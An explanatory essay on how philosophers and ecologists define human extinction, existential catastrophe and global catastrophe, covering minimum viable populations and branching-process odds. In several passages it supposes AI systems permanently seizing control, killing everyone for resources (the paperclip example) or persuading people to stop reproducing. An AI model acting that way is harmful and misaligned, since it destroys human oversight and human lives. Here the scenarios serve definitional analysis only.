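# Extinction, existential catastrophe and AI: why the line between them is hard to draw, and what that does to public warnings

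## What extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe mean

Human extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe are terms for the worst outcomes humanity could face. Researchers who study such outcomes give each term a different meaning, but public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often use them interchangeably. A war that killed 99% of people, about eight billion, might not be an existential catastrophe if the descendants of the 80 million or so survivors rebuilt cities, science and industry over the following centuries. AI systems that permanently took control of the world from humans might cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

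Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, and extinction risk is the chance of that outcome only. Neither the takeover nor the war is an extinction. The origin of the wider term helps explain why the takeover could still belong in the same class as an extinction, and why the war could fall outside it.

### Existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope, or how many people they affect, and by intensity, or how badly they affect each person. Scope ranges from personal through local to global, and intensity is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, terminal harms include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning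 that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

In this scheme, the prospect of recovery matters more than the number of dead. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade and even a worldwide dark age as endurable, provided the dark age passes. He calls such events extremely horrible, and endurable only in the sense that humanity could eventually recover. The 99% war is also endurable if the rebuilding really happens, but the takeover looks more like the life sentence, with no prospect of recovery.

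Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but can never develop much further), shrieks (an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation slowly loses what we value). A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, appears under both bangs and shrieks. It causes a bang if its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals that its makers gave it by mistake, which could happen without anyone dying.

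The usual argument for giving permanence so much weight goes back to a thought experiment that Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, published in 1984. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because killing the last 1% also ends human history. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how many future lives could be lost. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people now alive. This argument won't persuade someone who gives future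 lives little or no weight. But for anyone who accepts it, a disaster that leaves survivors but forfeits most of that future is comparable to extinction, so it needs a name.

The 2013 paper also revised the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and lasting destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". Bostrom added "premature" because everything ends eventually. If humanity achieves a reasonably large part of what it could have achieved and then dies out in the heat death of the universe, he calls that an existential success. He also added "desirable", which makes explicit that somebody has to judge which futures are worth having.

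Whether identifying an existential catastrophe requires a value judgement depends on the kind of catastrophe. Bostrom's revised list has four classes, built around "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productive capacity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. Humanity may go extinct before that point, survive but never reach it, reach it in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects afterwards. The first two classes have purely descriptive tests, but the last two depend on judgements about value. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable civilisation in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds. Whether that is a disaster depends on what one thinks gives a future its value. He compares the concept to "democracy". A jar of pebbles plainly isn't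 a democracy, whatever your politics, but nobody can classify some other objects without taking a position on values.

By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, so his category "human extinction" differs from human extinction in the ordinary sense. If our descendants changed so much that they formed a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but Bostrom would not count this as human extinction and might even consider it an improvement.

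Bostrom's papers imply that whether a war that killed 99% of people would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could recover, and not on the death toll alone. In 2013 he expected that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who calls a collapse existential has to explain why recovery would fail. He suggests that the disaster might destroy a resource needed for rebuilding, that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or that someone might discover a means of destruction so easy to use that tiny groups could bring down each new civilisation. In 2002 he had been more worried about recovery, because earlier generations may already have used up the coal, oil and ores that a primitive society could reach.

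In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020), also a philosopher at Oxford, simplified the idea and brought it to a general readership. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He drops technological maturity from the definition and relies instead on lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse. He sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). He expressly excludes "new dark ages", terrible though they would be, for the same reason that Bostrom did.

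People living in a dystopia of this kind may not recognise it as one, and may even approve of what is happening. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes several examples from Ord's book, including worlds that forever fail to recognise some grave injustice and worlds whose inhabitants deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, not realising how much less valuable the machines are. Ord compares such cases to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the damage to the child's later life may already be irreparable.

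Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes the nearly complete destruction of humanity's potential, such as a permanent collapse that leaves room for some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery. He says he leaves the thresholds vague, adding only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis would rather put "the vast majority" of our potential in the definition and use a different name for smaller permanent losses. This is tidier, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

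In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023), another Oxford philosopher, considers an easily understood definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and rejects it as too broad. It includes the inevitable end of the species in the very distant future and its replacement by worthy successors. She narrows the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but this leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much. After a nuclear war or pandemic, a small population might live at subsistence level and never regain advanced technology. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support without bringing extinction any nearer. Greaves therefore moves on to definitions based on lost value.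 She has some sympathy for readers who find "existential" an odd word for events in which nothing obviously stops existing, but she keeps it for continuity with earlier work. That is unfortunate, because newcomers who hear "existential risk" will reasonably think of death.

### Global catastrophe, and how the sets overlap

Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) popularized a looser term. A global catastrophic risk is one that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, whether or not the damage is permanent. The companion website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives two examples. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage falls short, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region escapes unharmed. The website gives no exact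 threshold within the thousandfold gap between these examples, on the grounds that one is not necessary at this stage. Later writers have often used a much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity.

Extinction is an existential catastrophe only if it comes early and leaves no successors who carry on what was valuable about us. The other existential catastrophes are locked-in dystopias and collapses from which humanity never recovers.

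Global catastrophe overlaps with both extinction and existential catastrophe. An asteroid impact that kills everyone is all three. A nuclear war that permanently ends civilisation but leaves scattered farmers and herders alive is a global and an existential catastrophe, but not an extinction. A pandemic that kills 50 million people is only a global catastrophe, and so is the war that kills 99% of people if the survivors' descendants recover. The bloodless takeover can be an existential catastrophe without being a global one, because it may cause no wave of deaths and no economic crash. Even extinction could in principle happen without a global catastrophe, if human fertility declined over many generations and nobody died early, though one could argue that the shrinking economy would count as one.

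An existential catastrophe does not have to begin as a very large disaster, so the terms do not run in order of severity from global catastrophe up to extinction. Someone who assumes they do will look for the wrong signs.

### The event and its probability

A catastrophe is an event, and a risk, in the sense that matters here, is the probability of that event. As Greaves puts it, an existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe. Writers in the field nevertheless swap the words. Convergence Analysis cites a paper on engineered pandemics whose model gives each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this would mean that only one such pandemic in ten thousand carries any danger of extinction. But any global pandemic carries some danger of extinction, however small, so the modellers presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause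 extinction.

Part of the trouble is that "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. In the last sense, if a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation. The word refers to a cause in "AI is an existential risk" and to a probability in "The existential risk from AI is 10%". Both are ordinary English, but only the second makes a claim that can be compared with another estimate.

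Probability here means a reasonable degree of belief, given what people know at the time. Some builders of the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the first detonation as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not yet rule out ignition.

An existential risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the term from Ord, along with his definition of existential risk, and note that the definition includes stagnation, collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. Their example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which may fall well short of an existential catastrophe but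 still push governments towards weapons that could cause one.

Confusing extinction with existential catastrophe leads to misread probabilities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that Ord gives unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. Ord's definition includes futures in which people survive, so this is not a one in ten chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's 2013 paper blurs the distinction when it calls estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century fairly typical, but supports that range with two figures for extinction alone. The first is a median of 19% from an informal poll, mainly of academics. The second comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumes a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century. Since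 extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, such figures can give only a lower bound for existential risk.

An existential catastrophe can also occur before the deaths it causes. Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years includes a slow process such as climate change if its point of no return falls within the century, even if the worst effects come later. People living at the time may be unable to tell that they have passed such a point. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover. The regime looks permanent, so the observer would naturally call it an existential catastrophe. But it might still fall, and if the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, the observer cannot yet know whether the term applies. The same observer could still have judged beforehand that such a takeover would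 probably last, and so that preventing it would reduce existential risk.

### Four questions about a threshold

Anyone who asks where the threshold lies between a catastrophe and the end of humanity may be asking any of four things.

- Who must be gone? The answer might be every member of *Homo sapiens*, or it might take in successors as well, such as evolved descendants or AI systems that could count as continuing humanity.
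- How much harm makes extinction follow? A disaster may leave survivors who are too few or too scattered to last, so the toll on the day does not fix the outcome.
- How much of the future must be lost? Bostrom's word is "drastic", and Ord's phrase is "the greater part".
- How permanent must the loss be? Bostrom requires permanence, while Ord allows a remote chance of recovery and does not say how remote.

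The question of who must be gone has the clearest answer of the four, at least for the biological species, because either some humans are alive or none are. The other three, the amount of harm, the share of the future and the chance of recovery, are matters of degree.

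## Human extinction: who has to be gone, and for how long

In the strict sense, humans go extinct when the last living member of *Homo sapiens* dies. *Human extinction*, a topic guide entry on the effective altruism movement's online EA Forum, uses this definition. Conservationists apply much the same test to every other species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a worldwide register of how close species are to dying out. Under the IUCN (2001) categories, a species is extinct when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died".

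### The last death

The IUCN rule combines a fact, the last death, with a standard of proof. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, separates the two. It defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died, and notes that typically nobody documents this at the time. According to Discover's *How Do We Know When a Species Is Extinct?*, the IUCN for decades allowed a species to be declared extinct after 50 years without a sighting, then tightened the rule in the 1990s. Before presuming a species extinct, assessors now need exhaustive surveys of its known and expected habitat, at suitable times of day and year, throughout its historic range.

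Confirming an extinction can take a long time. The slender-billed curlew, a migratory bird that once bred in western Siberia, has been missing since 1995, but the IUCN confirmed its extinction only in October 2025, according to Artensterben's *IUCN Red List 2025* (2025). For thirty years nobody could be sure whether any curlews were left, even though the question had a definite answer the whole time.

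The same would be true of people, although no human could ever confirm the result. A woman who believed she was the last person alive might be wrong because a submarine crew had survived on the other side of the world. Her uncertainty would not blur the line between one survivor and none. Strict extinction looks much sharper than a global catastrophe because its threshold is zero survivors, whereas someone has to choose how many deaths count as a global catastrophe.

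The rule still needs some care. Arnold Arboretum's *Gradations of extinction* calls the IUCN definition "clear and definite", then describes a published list of 571 extinct plants, including 195 that were extinct only in the wild. The IUCN has a separate category, Extinct in the Wild, for species that survive only in cultivation, in captivity or as naturalised populations well outside their past range. Read literally, that category would cover humans who survived only in a settlement on Mars, or only in pens kept by a more powerful species. Humans would not be extinct in either case, however bad the second might be.

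Extinction is harder to judge when a species survives only in storage. Some plants no longer grow anywhere but survive as seeds in a freezer, and the Red List used to class them as extinct. *Ex situ seed banks and the IUCN Red List* (2019) objected that this ignores the potential to restore them. The guidelines have since changed, and *Extinct, or 'just' extinct in the wild?*, from the botanic garden network BGCI, explains that assessors must now decide what counts as adequate storage and whether returning the plant to its habitat is feasible. So whether these plants count as extinct depends on what could happen next as well as on what is alive now.

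Suppose everyone dies, but thousands of frozen human embryos remain, along with machines that could gestate them and raise the children. Nobody can apply the strict definition to this case without first deciding whether a frozen embryo is a living member of *Homo sapiens*. If it isn't, humans become extinct when the last person dies and stop being extinct when the first child is born.

Whether that makes sense depends on whether extinction has to be permanent. The philosopher Émile Torres has defined it both ways. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) gives a minimal definition, under which human extinction has occurred if humans existed at one time and none exist at some later time, even if humans return after that. But in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, a Salon article, Torres (2023) defines "terminal extinction" as the disappearance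 of our species forever. If the embryos were eventually born, their birth would end a period of extinction under the minimal definition, but under the terminal one it would show that no extinction had taken place. Until the children were born or the freezers failed, nobody could know whether humans were terminally extinct. For most species the difference has no practical effect, because a species with no members and nothing in storage cannot return.

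### Going extinct and being extinct

A last generation that cannot have children raises a different difficulty. If a virus left everyone infertile but otherwise healthy, eight billion people would still be alive the next morning, and some of the youngest might live for another century. By the strict definition, humanity would not yet be extinct, but its extinction would be certain unless someone found a cure. Biologists sometimes call a species in this position functionally extinct, even though its members can still be alive and well. IPBES also applies the term to species with too few members to have any functional importance.

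Torres separates Going Extinct, a process or event, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows it, and compares them to dying and being dead. The infertile generation is going extinct. Being extinct starts exactly at the last death, but the process often has no exact beginning. A population will eventually disappear if its birth rate stays below replacement level, but the rate may recover, in which case the population was never going extinct. An observer can date the start of the process with confidence only once it has become irreversible or has finished. Whether a small group of survivors can still recover depends partly on its size.

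Torres introduced the distinction mainly to sort out why people think extinction would be bad. In one of the paper's scenarios, a superintelligent AI kills everyone on Earth within a week. In another, it persuades people everywhere that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years without anyone being killed. The process of going extinct differs greatly between the two scenarios, but the resulting condition is the same.

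People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction can be bad only because of how it happens. They condemn the massacre but have no objection to the voluntary decline. Those who hold a further-loss view think being extinct is also bad, for instance because it prevents future lives or leaves science and the arts unfinished. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A third group, the pro-extinctionists, think it would be better if humans no longer existed, though most of them reject killing as a means. Torres leans towards the equivalence view. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) also discusses the claim that extinction differs in kind from lesser catastrophes, which equivalence theorists dispute.

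All three groups can accept the same definition of extinction. They disagree about how good or bad extinction would be, and resolving that disagreement would not change when it begins.

### Who counts as human

The strict definition is only as precise as the boundary of the species. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that when we look back into evolutionary time we find Neanderthals, Denisovans and australopithecines, and may be unsure which to count as human. The same will be true when we look forward. If our descendants slowly evolve into another species, every child will belong to the same species as its parents, so *Homo sapiens* will disappear without any particular death being the last.

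Biologists already face a version of this problem. The IUCN first listed the brush-tailed bettong, an Australian marsupial, as extinct in July 2026, although nobody had recorded one since the 1920s, according to Artensterben's *2026* (2026). Zoologists had once failed to distinguish it from a relative, *Bettongia ogilbyi*. When two species are classified as one, the loss of either is not recorded as an extinction. *Extinct and Alive*, a paper on conservation, asks whether a species might count as extinct even while its members are alive, if technology has altered them enough.

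Many philosophers think the species is the wrong thing to track. Greaves reaches this conclusion while revising the idea that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Like Bostrom, she first adds "premature", to exclude extinction that comes as late as physics allows.

She then argues that human extinction would be worse, from an impartial point of view, than the extinction of another species because humans combine a greater capacity for well-being than most animals have with a high degree of intelligence. That intelligence has allowed huge increases in population and living standards, and might one day allow people to settle other planets. If those are the properties that matter, a successor with both could replace us without catastrophe, whether it was an evolved descendant, a genetically enhanced posthuman, an AI, or a competitor species that arose by natural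 mutation. She therefore replaces "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

The words "on Earth" also cause trouble. If Earth became uninhabitable after people had founded equally good settlements elsewhere, that would not be an existential catastrophe. But if life from Earth died out everywhere, the survival of unrelated aliens in another galaxy would not make up for the loss. Greaves therefore specifies where the life originated instead of where it lives, and arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

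Each of these changes addresses when an extinction would be bad. That is reasonable, since Greaves is defining a kind of catastrophe and not the ordinary phrase "human extinction". But the revised definition is less precise than a headcount, because it is unclear how early an extinction must come to be premature, or how clever a being must be to count as intelligent. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare elephants and crows, which are sentient and fairly clever, so the definition works only if "intelligent" means something close to human intelligence.

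Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be sentient. Torres concludes that if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, "humanity" in Bostrom's sense would survive, because the AI would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so "human extinction" would not have occurred. Bostrom need not find this outcome acceptable, because his definition of existential risk also covers the destruction of our potential for desirable development. But his sense of extinction leaves out the killing that most people have in mind when they hear that AI could cause human extinction. A definition that Greaves wrote with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, counts descendants as human, whether or not they are biological, only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under that definition, whether humanity had gone extinct would depend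 on the AI's moral status and on whether an AI that killed us would count as a descendant.

Torres's Salon article names these possibilities. Final extinction is terminal extinction without any successors. Normative extinction happens when successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres counts at least six types of extinction. In a 2023 episode of the FUTURES Podcast, *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*, Torres lists terminal, final and normative extinction alongside a fourth type, premature extinction.

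The types differ in how they apply to a standard example, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone for raw material. Our species disappears for good, so this is terminal extinction. It isn't final extinction, because the AI outlives us and is in that sense our successor. It is also normative extinction for anyone who thinks a successor should do something more worthwhile than make paperclips.

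Torres uses the typology to accuse many prominent people who warn about extinction from AI of caring about final and normative extinction but not terminal extinction, and says they would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right successors replaced us. Some writers do hold this view. In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued, speculatively, for engineering our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives. Two people can therefore both oppose "human extinction" while one hopes to preserve the species and the other hopes to replace it.

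But the accusation doesn't fit everyone who uses the broad definition. A person may not mind whether *Homo sapiens* still exists in a million years and still be horrified by a machine that kills eight billion people. Torres's later paper itself reports near-universal agreement that suffering and early death would make extinction bad. The EA Forum, which serves one of the movements Torres criticises, defines human extinction in terms of the species *Homo sapiens*.

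People who accept successors in principle may still disagree about which ones qualify. Mogensen describes two approaches. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will ask how much future beings resemble us in mind and body, and exclude descendants who have become radically alien. Someone who cares more about the values that govern the future may accept very alien descendants, provided they became so for the right reasons. On the second approach, two identical populations could differ in whether they continue humanity, because only one reached its values through changes we could endorse.

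### Survival without humanity

The definitions above allow humanity to outlive *Homo sapiens*. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns argues that humanity can also end before the species does. She begins with the simple view that humanity is all living humans and will become extinct, like the dodo, when its last member dies. She then tests this view against futures in which people survive but something important seems to have ended.

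Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that it has ended in each of three hypothetical cases. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but will never rebuild the population. In Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.

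The definition requires human bodies in order to exclude machines. Uploads, which are minds copied from brains into computers, might go on making discoveries and enjoying life, and so might a conscious AI. Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who still thinks humanity has been lost must explain why human bodies matter so much. Her own suggestion draws on the British philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. Objectively, it may make no difference which creatures write music, but it matters to us that humans do.

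This is a good reason for humans to want humans to continue. The requirement of flourishing is harder to accept, because it means humanity could be extinct while billions of miserable people are alive, and then come back from extinction when their government falls. It seems more natural to say that humanity has survived in a terrible condition. Finneron-Burns raises this alternative when she asks whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or only what gives it value. If flourishing only gives humanity value, Hell on Earth might be as bad as extinction, or worse, without being extinction.

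Her cases do show that most people hope for more than the bare survival of the species. But she also asks how many humans it takes to make up humanity, and compares this to asking how many grains make a heap, whereas the strict definition requires only one human.

### Five hard cases

The table applies four approaches to the same cases. Greaves's column shows whether each case meets her extinction-based definition of an existential catastrophe, assuming the event comes early enough to be premature.

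| Case | Strict definition | Greaves | Torres | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A last generation cannot have children but is still alive | Not extinct | Not extinct | None of the types yet | Not extinct while they flourish |
| Everyone is dead, but machines could revive stored embryos | Extinct, unless embryos count as living members | Unclear if the gap is temporary | Terminal only if no revival ever follows | Extinct, at least until a revival |
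| Humans gradually evolve into another species | Extinct, but from no exact moment | Not extinct, if the new species is intelligent and sentient | Terminal, not final | Unclear whether the new bodies are human |
| Sentient AI replaces humans | Extinct | Not extinct, if the AI is intelligent | Terminal, not final; normative if the AI lacks something else that matters | Extinct |
| AI without experience replaces humans | Extinct | Extinct | Terminal, not final; normative if successors must be conscious | Extinct |

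In a footnote, Greaves qualifies her verdict on AI that has no experiences. She allows that such an AI might go on to create many other beings with very good lives, in which case its takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, even though humans had died out. This fits her interest in value, but it is in tension with the wording of her definition if there is a gap before the new beings arrive.

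The last two rows also have a practical problem. Torres asks readers to imagine a world exactly like ours, with people who play music, run experiments and go to bars, except that none of them is conscious and their behaviour doesn't reveal it. If an AI civilisation could be like that, an observer might watch it for centuries without learning whether intelligent and sentient life from Earth, in Greaves's sense, still existed. The strict definition avoids this problem because checking for living humans does not require a theory of consciousness.

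Only a few of the doubts raised by these cases are about extinction as a state. One is whether frozen embryos count as living members of the species, and another is whether humans must be gone forever or only temporarily. A one-line definition would settle both. The infertile generation doesn't need one, since its members are plainly alive. The disagreements about evolved descendants, uploads and AI are about who counts as human. These are deeper because people's answers depend on what they value.

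Mogensen observes that, however one defines humanity, the sooner it goes extinct, the more likely its extinction is to coincide with that of *Homo sapiens*. For a pandemic in the next fifty years he is surely right, since no new human species will have evolved by then. AI is the exception, because a machine that killed everyone in that time would also be a candidate successor to humanity. People who agreed on every fact about the disaster could therefore still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct.

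## How much harm leads to extinction

A disaster could kill almost everyone and still leave many people alive. If 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people died, 82 million would survive, about the population of Germany. If 99.99% died, 820,000 would survive. Some forecasters count a fall to 5,000 people as extinction, and a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave so few.

Percentages make these outcomes look more alike than they are. A catastrophe that leaves 5,000 survivors has a death toll only about one percentage point higher than one that leaves 82 million, but there are over 16,000 times fewer people to rebuild. A worldwide total also doesn't show where the survivors live. If 99.99% of people died in every country, about 145,000 would remain in India, 34,000 in the United States and 40 in Iceland. The future of the survivors in Iceland would depend heavily on whether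 anyone could reach them by boat.

Extinction doesn't require a disaster or mass deaths. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that falling births could plausibly end the species around 2359, or around 2089 if society collapsed and births stopped. Nobody can forecast birth rates three centuries ahead, so the 2359 date deserves little weight.

A death toll therefore matters mainly because of how many people survive. Ecologists have spent decades trying to work out how small a population can get before it is in serious danger of dying out.

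### How few people are enough

The usual measure is the minimum viable population. Green, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines*, define it as the size at which a small, steady population has a tolerably low chance of dying out over a stated period. Someone has to choose both the risk and the period. One standard, which *Extinction in population dynamics* describes as widely accepted, is a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses 99% over only 100 years. If the yearly risk stays constant, a fish population that just meets the 100-year standard has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, which is below the 99% the longer standard requires.

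Small populations are vulnerable partly because of luck. If a group has only four children, there is a one in eight chance that all are the same sex. One bad harvest can kill a large share of a village, whereas a continent usually has a good harvest somewhere. Relatives are also more likely to have children together, so more children inherit two copies of a harmful gene.

These problems make each other worse. Inbreeding lowers fertility and causes more children to die young, which shrinks the group, leaves fewer unrelated partners and leads to more inbreeding. Biologists call this loop the extinction vortex, and it can wipe out a population long after the original danger has passed. But it works gradually, and a few newcomers or a lucky run of births can stop it.

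Many of the figures people quote for humans start from genetics. According to *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts*, Franklin proposed in 1980 that a population needs an effective size of more than 50 to stay healthy in the short term, and around 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to a changing environment. A population's effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. The real headcount is usually larger, because some people are too young or too old to have children and some have many more than others. An article in The Conversation on repopulating the world after an apocalypse equates an effective size of 50 with 250 to 500 people, and 500 with 2,500 to 5,000.

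The top of that range matches a figure for other species. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), a paper on computer simulations of evolving creatures, cites surveys in which the median minimum viable population was about 5,000. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half the species in such a survey need more than the median, and humans are unusual. We can store food, treat infections and keep track of who is related to whom, but we depend on skills that a small group could lose within a generation.

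Other estimates come from people planning starships that would carry many generations of passengers. *World ships* (2020) traces some of their disagreement to different assumptions about how human groups live. Moore held that even small groups have generally survived well, because they could move to new land after a local catastrophe, and when one group did die out there were always others elsewhere. Smith favoured larger numbers because he was considering a closed population that carries all its resources and has nowhere to go, and he expected a catastrophe to strike eventually. Marin's work belongs to a tradition that seeks the smallest crew that could succeed, because every extra passenger adds mass and cost.

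In Live Science, Pester quotes Smith's advice against planning for the bare minimum. Smith says an airliner bound for New York should carry more fuel than it needs to reach the runway. This is good advice for anyone designing a ship, but survivors of a disaster can't choose how many of them there are. A group smaller than the recommended size is in more danger than a larger one, but it may still survive.

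Small changes to a model can shift estimates of the minimum a good deal, even for well-studied animals. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* makes this criticism and reports that recent reviews prefer to use quasi-extinction, which means a fall below a chosen floor above zero. *A comparison of population viability measures* explains that ecologists estimate its probability as the share of simulated populations that drop below the floor at least once in a given period. If the floor is 500 animals and 30 of 1,000 simulated populations fall below it within a century, the probability of quasi-extinction is 3%, even if all 30 later recover.

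The minimum viable population is a useful warning threshold, but falling below it is easy to mistake for extinction itself. *Living on the edge*, a study of why the Neanderthals disappeared, counts a simulated population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, which is a reasonable shortcut. But the study also describes the minimum viable population as a "point of no return" beyond which extinction is certain, and this doesn't follow from the usual definition. If 5,000 people have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, 4,999 people have a chance very slightly below 99%.

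Real species have also survived very large declines. In *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006) used ancient DNA from two caves in Patagonia to reconstruct the population history of a burrowing rodent. Its effective population fell by 99.7%, from about 95,000 females to fewer than 300, and the species then persisted for at least 2,000 years with very little genetic variety. Effective population size is usually smaller than the actual number of animals, so thousands may still have been alive. The rodent is therefore better evidence that a species can survive a huge proportional loss than that it can survive with only a few hundred members.

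### Did our ancestors come close?

Humans may have gone through a similar episode. In 2023, Hu and colleagues inferred from genetic evidence that our ancestors had dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 900,000 years ago, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*. Using The Conversation's conversion, that would be between 6,400 and 12,800 people in all.

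The finding is disputed, and there are general reasons to be cautious about inferring ancient population sizes from genes. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data*, published three years before Hu's paper, found an apparent population crash 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago. The paper describes this crash as probably an artefact, partly because its age estimates become less accurate further back in time. The crash is older than the one Hu and colleagues describe, so it doesn't refute their finding, but it shows that such methods can produce a crash that never happened.

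An earlier analysis, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, dated a much milder decline, from an effective population size of 100,000 to 10,000, to about 980,000 years ago. The two dates are close, but the researchers assumed both population sizes for simplicity and estimated only the date. Their work therefore lends little support to a fall to 1,280, but doesn't rule one out.

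Even if Hu and colleagues are right, the bottleneck would show only that a population can recover from such low numbers, not that it is likely to. If a hundred populations of early humans had shrunk to 1,280 breeding individuals and 99 of them had died out, the descendants of the one that survived would find the same traces in their genes that we find in ours.

### Why the odds change smoothly

A simple calculation shows how the chance of avoiding extinction depends on the number of survivors. Suppose each woman has a random number of daughters who live to adulthood, with the same average for every woman in every generation, and partners are always available, so we need to count only women. Mathematicians call this a branching process. The number of daughters is often assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average. If the average is 1.1, the population grows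 by 10% per generation on average, but a third of women have no daughters who live to adulthood.

Let *q* be the chance that one woman's line of descent eventually dies out. Her line dies out only if every daughter's line does, and each daughter's line has the same chance *q* of doing so. For a Poisson distribution with average *m*, this gives the equation

*q* = e<sup>−*m*(1 − *q*)</sup>

With an average of 1.1, the chance that the line has ended is 0.33 after one generation, 0.48 after two and 0.56 after three. It eventually settles at 0.824, so most lines die out even though the population as a whole tends to grow.

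If the women's lines succeed or fail independently, a population with ten women is far less likely to die out than a population with one. All ten lines would have to fail, and the chance of that is 0.824^10, or about 14%. With fifty women it is about 0.006%. *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* applies the same rule to dividing cells. The table gives the chance that every line eventually dies out.

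| Women at the start | Average of 1.1 daughters | Average of 1.02 daughters | Average of exactly 1 daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 67% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.006% | 14% | 100% |
| 200 | Practically zero | 0.04% | 100% |

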